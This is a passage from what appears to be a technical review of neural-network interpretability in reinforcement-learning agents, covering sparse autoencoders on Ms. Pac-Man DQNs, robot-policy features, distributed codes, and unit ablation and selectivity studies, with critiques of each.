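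4. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the offset to shrink the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, averaged over many frames.

The limit of 50 should make the entries readable. If "edible ghost to the left" always adds the same direction to the layer, an entry with exactly that direction rebuilds this part of the activations with one of the 50 places, whereas a dictionary of arbitrary mixtures would need several. The details vary by implementation. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies models that control robots, for example, also rescales the activations and adds a loss term that trains neglected entries on the remaining error.

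This loss doesn't include Q-values or the score, so an entry can represent something that varies a lot in the layer but has no influence on the agent's choice. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tested autoencoders on a toy network whose true features are known, points out that even when a dictionary entry has the correct direction, the encoder can fail to activate it when the feature is present.

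### Twenty-four networks for *Ms. Pac-Man*

*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) is the only study here to apply sparse autoencoders to DQNs. DuPlessie trained 24 DQNs on *Ms. Pac-Man* for 20,000 games each. The networks are small, with fewer than 880,000 weights in three convolutional and three fully connected layers. They receive one colour frame at a time, unlike the network of Mnih and colleagues. The game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time to keep the agents from memorising one good sequence of moves. The trained networks' mean scores ranged from 358 to 2,411.

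Each network then played another 20,000 games, and DuPlessie trained an autoencoder with 2,048 dictionary entries and $k=50$ on the activations of its 512-unit second-to-last layer. Over a sample of 2,500 games, 70–85% of the entries in these dictionaries never activated and so counted as dead features. The count may include a few that are just very rare, but 17 of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live entries than the layer has units.

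DuPlessie judged features by hand, asking whether the frames that activate a feature have something in common and whether its effect on the agent's choice makes sense for those frames. Most of the features that were neither very common nor very rare passed, but a large minority did not. The paper describes two features in detail, with the effect of ablating each:

| Feature | Active on | Strongest when | Effect on the agent's preferences, from ablation |
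|---|---|---|---|
| 748 | 7.97% of frames | The player is leaving the bottom right corner after eating a power pellet | Against down and right, for various moves up and left |
| 63, common case | 0.56% of frames (both cases) | The player is heading for the power pellet in the top right corner | For up and right |
| 63, rarer case | | A ghost that the player could eat is in the upper right | For right, against left, weakly against up |

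Feature 748 is the best evidence in the study. The effect of changing it fits its label, since the player has just collected most of the points in that corner and has little reason to turn back. This goes further than the Blackjack labels of Jiang and colleagues, because DuPlessie changed the feature rather than the state of the game. But the experiment only tests the network's output on given frames. The study doesn't report how ablating a feature changes the score over a whole game, or whether the agent starts to waste time in the corner. The label also covers only the feature's strongest activations, although the feature is active on about one frame in twelve.

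Feature 63 is a harder case. DuPlessie regards it as a failure of the autoencoder to separate two concepts. The usual explanation is that the dictionary is too small, but this one had well over a thousand unused entries. Perhaps the layer represents the two situations similarly. In both, the player is near the top right and should go right, so the layer may not need to distinguish them to produce Q-values.

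The two different effects are also puzzling. If the layer feeds the Q-values linearly, removing a feature with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$ changes the Q-value of action $a$ by $-z_j\,(w_a\cdot d_j)$, where $w_a$ contains the weights from the layer to that action. The activation can scale these changes but cannot reverse the change for one action only, as seems to happen for "up". There must be a nonlinear step between the feature and the Q-values. The output might have a ReLU, since according to the paper all layers use one, or another entry might take the vacant place among the top 50. DuPlessie does not say how the ablation handled this.

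For the paper's headline result, DuPlessie fitted a quadratic curve that predicts a network's mean score from the number of live features in its autoencoder. The highest-scoring networks tended to have a moderate number, and the lowest-scoring had very few or very many. The fit explains about a third of the variation in score ($R^2=0.332$, or 0.268 after correcting for the number of fitted terms), with $p=0.0146$. DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be capturing something like the true number of features the game requires.

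With only 24 networks and a flexible curve, this is weak support for such a strong interpretation. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Each autoencoder was trained on games played by its own DQN, and an agent that dies early or gets stuck in a corner produces a narrower range of frames. Fewer entries would then activate, however the layer encodes information. Running all 24 networks on the same set of frames would remove this difference.

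The count does not support the premise that the layer has more features than units, which is the reason for expecting superposition and using a sparse autoencoder. A layer of 512 units has room for 512 perpendicular directions, so 400 features need not overlap. The features are also not particularly rare on average. Since 50 entries are active on every frame, the average live feature in a dictionary with fewer than 512 live entries is active on more than 9.8% of frames, although many are much rarer. DuPlessie considers features above roughly 10% unlikely to be interpretable. Superposition is still possible. If the layer's activity fills only 100 dimensions, 400 features would have to share them, and feature 63 suggests that the autoencoder counts some pairs of features as one.

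Even without superposition, features could be better units of computation than neurons, because 400 perpendicular directions need not line up with the neurons' axes. DuPlessie asserts that they don't, because networks in general have no reason to align features with neurons, but the study doesn't test this, and the ReLU is at least some reason to expect alignment. Nobody scored the 512 neurons on the same frames and by the same standards as the features. Taufeeque and colleagues made that comparison for Sokoban, and single channels came out slightly ahead. The study also didn't train an autoencoder on a DQN with random weights, which would show how many readable features come from the game's images alone.

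### Hidden rules and robot arms

Other work from 2026 makes some of these comparisons, though in networks much less like a DQN. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that learned first from examples and then through a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets according to one of two rules, and has to work out from rejected moves which rule applies. It usually tries one rule and switches if the first move fails.

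Tan and colleagues matched dictionary entries with concepts such as "the agent is choosing a circle". For each bucket, they found entries that were individually right at least 80% of the time when active. As a group, these entries covered every move to that bucket but were right only 51% of the time, because each added its own false alarms. One entry activated on opening moves that put a circle in bucket 1. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected of a guess about the rule. These results match activations with behaviour, but they don't test whether changing a feature changes the agent's next move. The training loss also rewarded the autoencoder for features that predict the agent's own action scores, so it is not very surprising that some features correspond to buckets.

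The tests in the robot studies are stronger, but they were done on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Because they differ from a DQN in both training and architecture, the results may not apply to a DQN.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, compared features with single neurons, a comparison that is missing for DQNs. A program named a feature after a concept, such as "the gripper is about to close", only if the concept was true on at least 90% of the occasions when the feature was active, and the name had to hold again on new episodes. In a model called OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 features per group of tasks kept their names from new starting positions. No neuron, random direction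 or feature from an untrained copy of the model did. This is the strongest evidence here for features over single neurons. However, a feature could keep its name while missing up to 95% of the cases in which the concept was true.

The advantage of features shrinks close to the output. Another model, π0.5, produces movements with a separate component called the action expert. In that component, neurons were named for 6 to 8 concepts per task and features for 7 to 10. Features were still well ahead for decisions about one particular step of a planned movement, with six features named and one neuron. If the pattern carries over to a DQN, features should gain least over units in the last hidden layer, which is one step from the Q-values.

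Ahmed and colleagues then held single features at one and a half times their highest recorded value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 directions of movement, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random activation directions of the same size raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. An activation direction fitted to labelled examples steered the robot about as well as the dictionary's features, so those features are effective but not unusually so. In π0.5, holding the feature for "move forward along the x-axis" at a high value lowered the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. The feature's name correctly described when it was active, but increasing its value had the opposite effect on movement. Ordinary linear probes for the same movement also pointed the wrong way.

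Testing whether the policy normally relies on a feature requires removing it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set features to zero one at a time and counted how many tasks the policy completed. They chose features whose activation changes at key moments, such as a grasp, and compared them with randomly chosen live features.

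| Part of the model | No edit | One event-related feature at zero | One random live feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, some single features clearly matter. Hardly any do in the backbone of π0.5, which processes images and instructions, as would be expected if the computation were spread across many features. In π0.5's action expert, removing one feature ruins performance on nearly every task. If removing a feature stops the robot from doing any task, the feature is necessary, but this is poor evidence for a label as narrow as "grasp". Jin and colleagues interpret the result as broad sensitivity, and in both OpenVLA and the action expert, the damage was about the same on tasks for which they had not selected the feature.

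Ahmed and colleagues' OpenVLA dictionaries also resemble DuPlessie's. At layer 31, only 8% of the 32,768 entries were live, or about 2,600 for a layer 4,096 numbers wide. So a dictionary with fewer live features than the layer has dimensions can still contain features with large effects on performance. But 84% of the dictionary entries for an untrained copy of OpenVLA were also dead, so a high share of dead entries does not show that a network has learned anything.

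*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), by Rogers, Lin and Brown, uses features for a more modest purpose, to predict whether an attempt by OpenVLA will fail. Predictions from the features were about as good as those from the raw activations (0.81 against 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The dictionary had therefore kept information that a separate program could read, but this is a lower standard than keeping what the network itself needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the robot failed every task, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the activations' variance. The same swap barely reduced π0.5's performance. DuPlessie writes that the autoencoders model the DQNs' hidden layer extremely well, but does not report what the DQNs score when they play from the reconstruction.

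## The case for distributed representations

On the third view, a network represents a situation as a pattern of activity over many units, and any one unit shows only part of the pattern. Labelled neurons and feature dictionaries instead divide a layer into parts that a researcher can name one at a time. The classic statement of the third view is "Distributed Representations", a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. It defines a distributed representation as one in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things.

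A distributed code has a large capacity. Eight units that are either on or off can distinguish only eight ball positions if each position has its own unit, but 70 if each position switches on four of them, because there are 70 ways to choose four from eight. The drawback is that, unlike a code with one unit per position, a distributed code can become ambiguous when two objects are present together. If two ghosts switch on four units each, nearly the whole layer may be on, and the next layer can't recover which two patterns are mixed.

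Overlapping patterns also let a network generalise, and the readout of a DQN shows how. Suppose that on frame $s$ the target exceeds the Q-value of action $a$ by an error $\delta$. Training then changes the weights from the last hidden layer to that action by $\eta\,\delta\,h(s)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. On any other frame $s'$, this changes the Q-value of the same action by

$$\Delta Q(s',a)=\eta\,\delta\;h(s)\cdot h(s')$$

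If the two frames activate different units, the product is zero and what the network learns from one doesn't transfer to the other. If they share units, what the network learns about a ghost three squares away also applies to a ghost two squares away. It also applies, undesirably, to an edible ghost if that frame activates the same units.

In the weaker version of the case for distributed representations, a property is spread over many units but may still have a fixed direction, which conflicts with the case for single neurons but not with the case for learned features. In the stronger version, fixed directions aren't the units of computation either, because the effect of any part of a layer depends on the rest of the layer. The stronger version can't be right about the last step of a DQN, which adds up the contributions $w_{ai}h_i$, but it could be right about earlier layers, where a later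 ReLU may block or pass a unit's contribution depending on the other units.

### Clusters of game situations

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) studied whole patterns of activity in deep Q-networks trained on *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Pacman*. They recorded the 512 outputs of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and reduced them to 50 dimensions. They used the t-SNE algorithm to draw a map that places states with similar activity close together. They coloured the map by quantities extracted from the game, such as the position of the ball, and interpreted the clusters by hand.

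In *Breakout* the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets trapped above the wall. Three neighbouring clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging, and differed in the ball's position and direction. The agent left these clusters only when the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those of the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer reflects the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels.

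In *Seaquest* the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. Surfacing without a diver costs a life. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. Having a diver did not raise the value estimates, but the agent surfaced to refuel when oxygen ran low if it had one, and stopped just short of the surface if it didn't. So the pattern of activity for "diver on board" seems to affect the choice between actions without much changing the overall level of the Q-values.

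The *Pacman* map divided mainly by the number of bricks left to eat, and states in the same cluster shared a brick pattern and a player location. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order at very regular times. In one cluster, the agent was hiding from the ghosts in a corner. The largest differences in this layer therefore concern the stage of the game, and "ghost nearby" would be at most a smaller variation within a stage.

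These maps show that the layer as a whole separates situations that matter for play, but they don't show that the separation requires many units. If one unit put out 10 whenever there was a tunnel and 0 otherwise, while the other 511 hardly changed, the map would split into the same two regions. Zahavy and colleagues did not compare the clusters with individual units. They also did not ablate anything, so the maps don't show which differences between clusters affect the Q-values.

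In *Rastermap*, Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024) grouped units instead of states. Their algorithm, designed for recordings from animal brains, orders neurons so that neighbours have similar activity over time. They applied it to QR-DQN agents for four Atari games. A QR-DQN is a variant of the DQN that estimates the distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. They sorted the units from all layers together by their activity over ten games, then averaged the activity of each group of 50 neighbours.

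In *Pong*, groups of units activated in sequences that repeated with each rally, and different groups were active when the ball moved right than when it moved left. The sequences were less orderly in *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*. In the driving game *Enduro*, where the scenery changes between day, night, fog and ice, mostly separate groups of units were active in each setting. The few units active in several settings were generally in the higher layers.

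The *Enduro* result fits only half of the 1986 definition, because many units respond to each setting but most of them respond to just one. The convolutional layers probably dominate the plot. With the standard DQN layer sizes, they have 21,120 units, compared with 512 in the next layer. Because convolutional units receive input from small patches of the screen, one would expect their activity to change when the whole screen turns dark. Averaging 50 units at a time also hides differences among them. Stringer and colleagues recommend such plots as a first look at the data, to be followed by quantitative analysis.

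### How to measure the spread of a code

Readers have to judge the amount of spread by eye in a map or a sorted plot. Three common measures quantify it, but each gives the same result for some codes that differ in important ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Codes it doesn't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | Units whose average output is above a threshold | 64 units that are always on, and 64 that take turns |
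| Sparsity | The share of units active on a typical frame | The same three units on every frame, and a different three each time |
| Participation ratio | The dimensions in which the layer's activity varies | Properties on separate units, and the same properties mixed across units |

To find the participation ratio, one records a layer's outputs over many frames and computes their covariance matrix $C$, which describes how each pair of units varies together. The eigenvalues of $C$, written $\lambda$, are the variances of the activity along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

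$$PR=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If four directions each have variance 1, the ratio is $4^2/4=4$. If the variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is $13^2/103$, or about 1.64, because most of the variation is along one direction.

Rotating the axes of the layer by a matrix $R$ turns $C$ into $RCR^{\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the ratio doesn't change. Suppose the height of the ball is the only thing that varies in a layer of two units. If unit 1 carries it alone, with variance 4, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0 and the ratio is 1. If both units carry it equally, each has variance 2 and they rise and fall together. The eigenvalues are again 4 and 0, and the ratio is again 1. The participation ratio therefore counts dimensions, and whether those dimensions line up with single units is a separate question. (The rotation would matter to the ReLU, as the two *Pong* networks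 A and B showed, but the ratio depends only on the recorded outputs.)

A direction with a large variance need not be important. In a DQN, the direction with variance 10 might represent the overall value of the state, which raises all Q-values together. The three small directions might then determine every move, although a reader would infer from the ratio of 1.64 that the layer represented little besides the large one.

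### Few units or many in *Pong*

In Norton's policy networks, two fully connected layers of 64 units follow the convolutional layers. Across several versions of *Pong*, agents with frozen random filters used between 1 and 11 units in the first of the two, and agents with trained filters used 58 to 64. The lower end of the frozen range comes with poor play: five agents with one or two active units had average scores between −11.5 and −0.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. (The paper is also inconsistent about the deterministic version of the game, giving 1–3 units in its main comparison and 3–8 in a list of individual runs.)

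The agents below all trained with the same settings, on a version of the game that increasingly often repeated the previous action.

| Filters | Active units, first layer | Active units, second layer | Participation ratio, second layer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 54 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Frozen | 7 | 46 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| Frozen | 11 | 57 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Trained | 64 | 64 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
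| Trained | 64 | 64 | 12.6 | 20.5 |
| Trained | 64 | 64 | 29.1 | 14.4 |

The frozen networks look almost like a local code in the first layer, but in the second layer their activity spreads again over about 50 units. In all three networks, the participation ratio in the second layer is also larger than the number of active first-layer units feeding it. Five units can vary in only five dimensions, but each ReLU in the next layer sets a different combination of them to zero below a threshold. The outputs are then no longer weighted sums of each other, so they can vary in more than five dimensions. A participation ratio of 10 is therefore not evidence that a network tracks ten properties of the game.

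The two strong agents with trained filters have 64 active units and a ratio of about 12 in the same layer, so the units can't all vary independently and by the same amount. Some units may vary much more than the rest, or many units may vary together. The distributed view would predict that units vary together, but twelve detectors with about five copies each would too. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a shared code from a set of copies, which is not a distributed representation in the 1986 sense because each copy still detects only one thing.

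Agents with more dimensions did not play better. Among nine agents with trained filters, the four with ratios up to 12.6 scored at least 18, while the five with ratios of 17.7 or more scored below 15. Norton calls this only suggestive because nine agents are a small sample. Two of the four higher-scoring agents were also measured very early in training, so their ratios may partly reflect that.

An agent with only three active units gives a better reason to consider units jointly. Norton measured how well each unit distinguishes the actions "up", "down" and "stay" by comparing the gaps between its average outputs for the three actions with its variation within each action. Units 42 and 47 scored 0.72 and 0.80, while unit 54 scored 0.014. Yet zeroing unit 54 cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, so anyone using this measure to find units that help to choose actions would have missed an important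 one.

Norton's explanation is that unit 54 encodes the value of the state. This is incomplete, because a PPO agent uses its value estimate only during training and plays from its action probabilities alone. Unit 54 must affect those probabilities too. Perhaps it changes how the next layer responds to the other two units, as the distributed view predicts. Or the next layer may rely on the unit's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes. Holding the unit at its average instead of zeroing it would distinguish between these two explanations.

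### A ratio of 3.6 in *Breakout*

In *Breakout*, an agent with trained filters had about 51 active units but a participation ratio of only 3.6, while agents with frozen filters had 17 to 25 active units and ratios of roughly 10 to 14. Norton concludes that training the filters produces broad but redundant activity. The proposed reason is that trained convolutional layers can supply the same signal to many units without penalty, and that averaging over the copies reduces noise.

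Norton counted the 51 units in the first fully connected layer but measured the ratio in the second. The ratio depends on how the agent is tested. The same trained agent had a ratio of 8.9 when tested in a version of the game that doesn't repeat actions at random, close to the average of 9.5 for three frozen-filter agents tested the same way. A second trained agent also had a low ratio, 3.7, in the version with random repeats, so the low figure is not unique to one network.

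A low ratio can also arise without redundancy. If 64 units vary independently, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1, the ratio is $163^2/10{,}063$, or about 2.6. The ratio is low here because a single unit dominates the variance, which is close to the opposite of a code that many units share. Distinguishing the two cases would require the variances of the individual units and the correlations between them.

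### Active units that do nothing

Norton's removal test, which sets every active unit in a layer to zero, can't determine how a trained network distributes its code across its units. When only 5 of 64 units were active, the test could be compared with zeroing the other 59. The agent still played well without those 59, so they were not needed. When all 64 are active, there are no inactive units to use for this comparison. Zeroing all 64 gives the later layers the same input whatever is on the screen, so the agent can only repeat one action. Its score falls to −21 whether the layer had one property per unit or spread every property over all 64.

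*Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, shows that active units may do nothing. Always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best possible score. One agent with four active units in the first fully connected layer scored 22.0, and it scored 21.9 with those units set to zero. Another agent had no active units in either layer and still scored 21.1, because the network's constants were enough to select "up" on every frame.

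Norton takes a score that falls to zero after ablation as confirmation that the active units carry real information, and counts two frozen-filter agents as confirmed. But both agents scored about 21 before the ablation, no better than always pressing "up". Removing their units may only have changed which action the network repeats. In one agent, zeroing the active units in the first layer gave a score of 0.0, while zeroing those in the second gave 22.4, slightly above its normal score. Either ablation leaves the agent repeating one action, and the score depends on whether that action is "up". The test requires an agent that plays better than it would by repeating any single action.

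### Dormant and dominant units

Units in the same layer often contribute very unequally. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines Atari agents, DQNs among them, and reports that the number of nearly inactive units grows steadily during training. It compares each unit's average activation with the average for the layer. For a layer of $H$ units,

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

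and a unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. If four units have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the layer's average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

A growing number of dormant units means that the network spreads its computation over fewer units than its size suggests. However, the dormancy score is biased against the single-neuron view, because it can count the rarely active units of a local code as dormant. For example, a unit that outputs 2 on the 1% of frames with an edible ghost to the left, and 0 on the rest, has an average output of 0.02. If the layer's average is 0.5, the unit's score is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, it counts as dormant even if it determines the move whenever it activates.

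Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, raise a different objection to the score. In agents that control simulated bodies, they found that it misjudges units in networks with parallel branches, normalisation layers or activation functions other than the ReLU. They replace the activation in the formula with the size of the loss gradient at the unit, which is meant to measure whether the unit can still learn. In simple networks, resetting inactive units worked about equally well with either measure, so the objection is weaker for a plain DQN.

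Neither the gradient nor the dormancy score measures a unit's contribution to a decision. In the last hidden layer of a DQN, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $h_i$ is $-2(y-Q(s,a))\,w_{ai}$, so it ranks the layer's units by their outgoing weights. The dormancy score ranks them by their activations. A unit's contribution to the Q-value is the product $w_{ai}h_i$. A unit with an average output of only 0.1 can therefore change the difference between two actions' Q-values by 0.5 on average, if its weights for them differ by 5.

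In *Understanding the Effects of Neuron Dominance in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the opposite imbalance, in which some units dominate. Dominance alone would not justify labelling single units, since a unit could dominate a layer and still respond to a mixture of properties. But it would undermine the idea that the units in a pattern are roughly interchangeable. If three units of a DQN accounted for most of the difference between its values for "left" and "right", an explanation of that choice should mention them.

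### Sparse codes as a middle position

Some codes fall between using one unit per property and using every unit for every property. They activate a few units on each frame, and the selection changes with the situation. The formula for $\Delta Q(s',a)$ shows why these codes appeal to reinforcement learning researchers. If two unrelated frames each activate 10 of 256 units at random, they share 0.4 units on average, so learning about one barely affects the other. If each activates 128 units, they share 64 on average, and every update disturbs what the network has learned about other frames. Similar frames can still share most of their ten units, which preserves some generalisation.

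The frozen-filter *Pong* networks use the same few units for every frame and never use the rest, so they are not sparse in this sense. A trained network with 64 active units by Norton's count could still have a sparse code, because the count includes any unit whose average output exceeds 0.01, even if it activates on only a few frames. The *Enduro* groups come closer to a sparse code, since different units take over when the scenery changes.

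Sparse weights differ from sparse activity. Norton cites Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), who gradually removed 90–95% of the weights in Atari agents that learn Q-values and found that performance improved. Many of the weights in a dense network are therefore unnecessary for good play, and some of what looks like distributed computation may be an accident of training. The result doesn't show whether the remaining units are easier to label.

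Sparse codes partly support both sides of the argument about labeling single units. Each active unit narrows down the situation considerably, so its label can be informative. But if "ball near the top" activates ten units and "ball near the top, moving left" activates seven of the same ten, no single unit represents either property, and anyone explaining the network has to refer to the group.

### What the distributed view forbids

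Defenders of the distributed view can say that any labelled unit is only the most visible part of a larger pattern. If they can always say this, no result could count against their view, so they need to specify which results it rules out.

If many units jointly represent a property, a weighted sum of all of them should predict it much better than the best single unit does. In the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe using every channel predicted the agent's next move little better than the best single channel did, so that property is not distributed across channels in that network. If representations are distributed, a small group of units should also not be enough to keep the agent playing normally. In the first layer of the frozen-filter *Pong* networks, however, five of the 64 units were enough, though those five could still represent information jointly.

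The other half of the definition, that each unit takes part in many properties, rules out a unit whose loss destroys one ability and spares the rest. The CoinRun network had something very like such a unit: removing a direction close to a single channel made the agent run into buzzsaws but didn't change how it handled enemies. This result also counts against the stronger version of the view, which doesn't allow a fixed direction to have such a specific role. Copies are harder to distinguish from a distributed representation, because a network with ten identical ghost units keeps working after losing any one of them, just as a distributed network might, but each copy can be read by itself.

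No one has made any of these comparisons for a DQN trained on Atari games, although the data for one exist. Zahavy and colleagues recorded all 512 activations in the last hidden layer for *Breakout* and, for the same states, whether there was a tunnel through the wall. One could find the single unit that best predicts the tunnel and compare it, on new games of *Breakout*, with a weighted sum of all 512. Suppose the sum were right 96% of the time. If the single unit were right 95% of the time, the distributed view would be wrong about that property in that layer. If the unit were right only 65% of the time, labeling any one unit "tunnel" would leave out most of what the layer represents about the tunnel.

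## Whether a selective unit does what its label says

Suppose someone did find a single unit in a *Breakout* network that tracks the tunnel through the wall almost perfectly. The unit would be highly selective, meaning that its activation depends on one property much more than on others. People who think single units are the units of computation would expect the network to handle the tunnel badly without it. On the distributed view, the unit may just happen to align with part of a larger pattern, and removing it could do little harm. Selectivity supports the activation claim, but the two views first disagree about whether it is also good evidence for the effect claim.

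### What happened with image classifiers

The question came up earlier for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "bus" and "dog". One index of class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

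A unit that averages 3 on buses and 1 on everything else scores 0.5 for selectivity, and one that responds only to buses scores 1. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews the experiments that used such measures. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found little sign that selective units were more important than the rest. Networks with more selective units also did no better on new pictures, and sometimes did worse.

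In the same year, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy for each class separately and found damage that overall accuracy had hidden. Removing a selective unit lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always the one in the unit's label, and often raised it for others. Even without those gains, overall accuracy would barely change. If a test has 100 equally common classes and removing a unit cuts accuracy on buses from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. When Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively, selectivity looked mildly beneficial. The results probably differ because of redundancy, which can hide the loss of any one unit.

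Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead. They subtracted a term from the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selective channels, and a positive one rewards them. Discouraging selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on test images by over 2%. In ResNet20, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Discouraging selectivity in single channels also reduced it in mixtures of channels, so the networks had not simply moved it there.

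Removing a unit from a trained network can show that the network uses it, given that the rest of the network developed with the unit present. It can't show whether the network had to learn a selective unit at all. Changing the loss can show that, but it produces a different network. A classifier that can learn to do without selective units may still rely on them when ordinary training produces them. The result therefore doesn't fully support the suggestion by Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring for understanding networks.

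Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. A unit that detects curved edges responds to wheels, balls and faces, so it gets a low class-selectivity score even if "curve" describes it exactly. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita (2018) in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. A DQN has no classes, but the nearest equivalent is probably its actions, while things on the screen are more like edges. So if the classifier results apply to DQNs at all, they cast more doubt on "go left" units than on ball detectors.

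The second paper also proposes a stricter test. If single selective neurons matter, removing one should lower accuracy on inputs that contain its feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network relies more on selectivity spread across neurons, removing a mixed direction for the same feature should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons does. Each of the experiments on reinforcement learning agents below carries out only part of this test.

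### Twenty units at a time in a pole-balancing agent

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained agents with DDPG, in which a policy network (the actor) chooses actions and another network (the critic) estimates their Q-values. They damaged only the actor. In the main task, the agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and then balance it. They set a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, compared the return with the undamaged agent's, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. In the first hidden layer, which has 400 units, zeroing a block of 20 usually made little difference, but the agent failed the task when either units 100–119 or units 270–289 were zeroed.

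Meyes and colleagues chose the blocks by position, not by selectivity. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each block is in effect a random sample of 20. The experiment therefore doesn't test any labels, but it does show that removing units blindly usually has very little effect and occasionally causes a complete failure. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half. If the agent could still do the task without units 90–109 and without units 110–129, then the failure without units 100–119 would have come from losing units in both halves at once, not from losing any single unit.

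Meyes and colleagues base a conclusion about selectivity on the correlation between each unit's activation and the actor's output over an episode. In the intact network, most of these correlations were weak. Without units 100–119, the remaining units correlated more strongly with the actions, and they infer that units with distinct individual roles make a network less robust. But they measured these correlations while the damaged agent was failing, and the failure could have caused them. An agent stuck in a repetitive failure produces the same few states and actions over and over, so many units will correlate with the actions whatever their role.

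The pattern also varies between cases. Removing units 270–289 ruined performance, and the correlations were unusually low. Higher returns generally went with stronger correlations in a task with a pendulum but no cart. An agent that only had to balance the pole could usually lose up to half of its first layer without harm. These differences are hard to interpret because there was only one trained agent per task, but they don't support a general rule that selective units are unimportant.

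### The same rule in two parts of a virtual rodent

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) chose units by their activity. The recurrent network that controls their simulated rat has a core, which learns from estimating future reward, and policy layers, which use the core's output to produce movements. In one task, the rat had to touch an orb with a forepaw, then again 800 milliseconds later.

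Merel and colleagues studied two trained networks, each with its own habitual movement for reaching the orb. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during that movement, then held groups of units at their average values between the two touches. Holding 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted one rodent's spinning jump. Holding movement-related units in the core left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the orb.

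They don't report a control in which they held 64 units unrelated to the movement. The layer has 128 units, and a rodent that loses any half of them might be unable to jump. The comparison between layers is more informative, because the same selection rule picked units whose effects differed by layer. A unit's activity during a jump is therefore a poor guide to whether the jump depends on it.

The architecture may account for part of the difference. The policy layers also receive information about the body and the camera image through connections that bypass the core, so they can still produce a jump when the core is damaged. A plain DQN has no such bypass. It also has no separate policy layers, because it chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so neither the core nor the policy layers of the rodent's network closely match a DQN.

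Merel and colleagues also tested whether they could make the rodent spin at the wrong time by overwriting the state of units with their average activity during a spin. This sometimes worked, more reliably when they stimulated layers near the output. Stimulating the core rarely produced spins and instead caused occasional dashes, like those the rodent makes when searching for a target.

### Units that follow the value of a state or action

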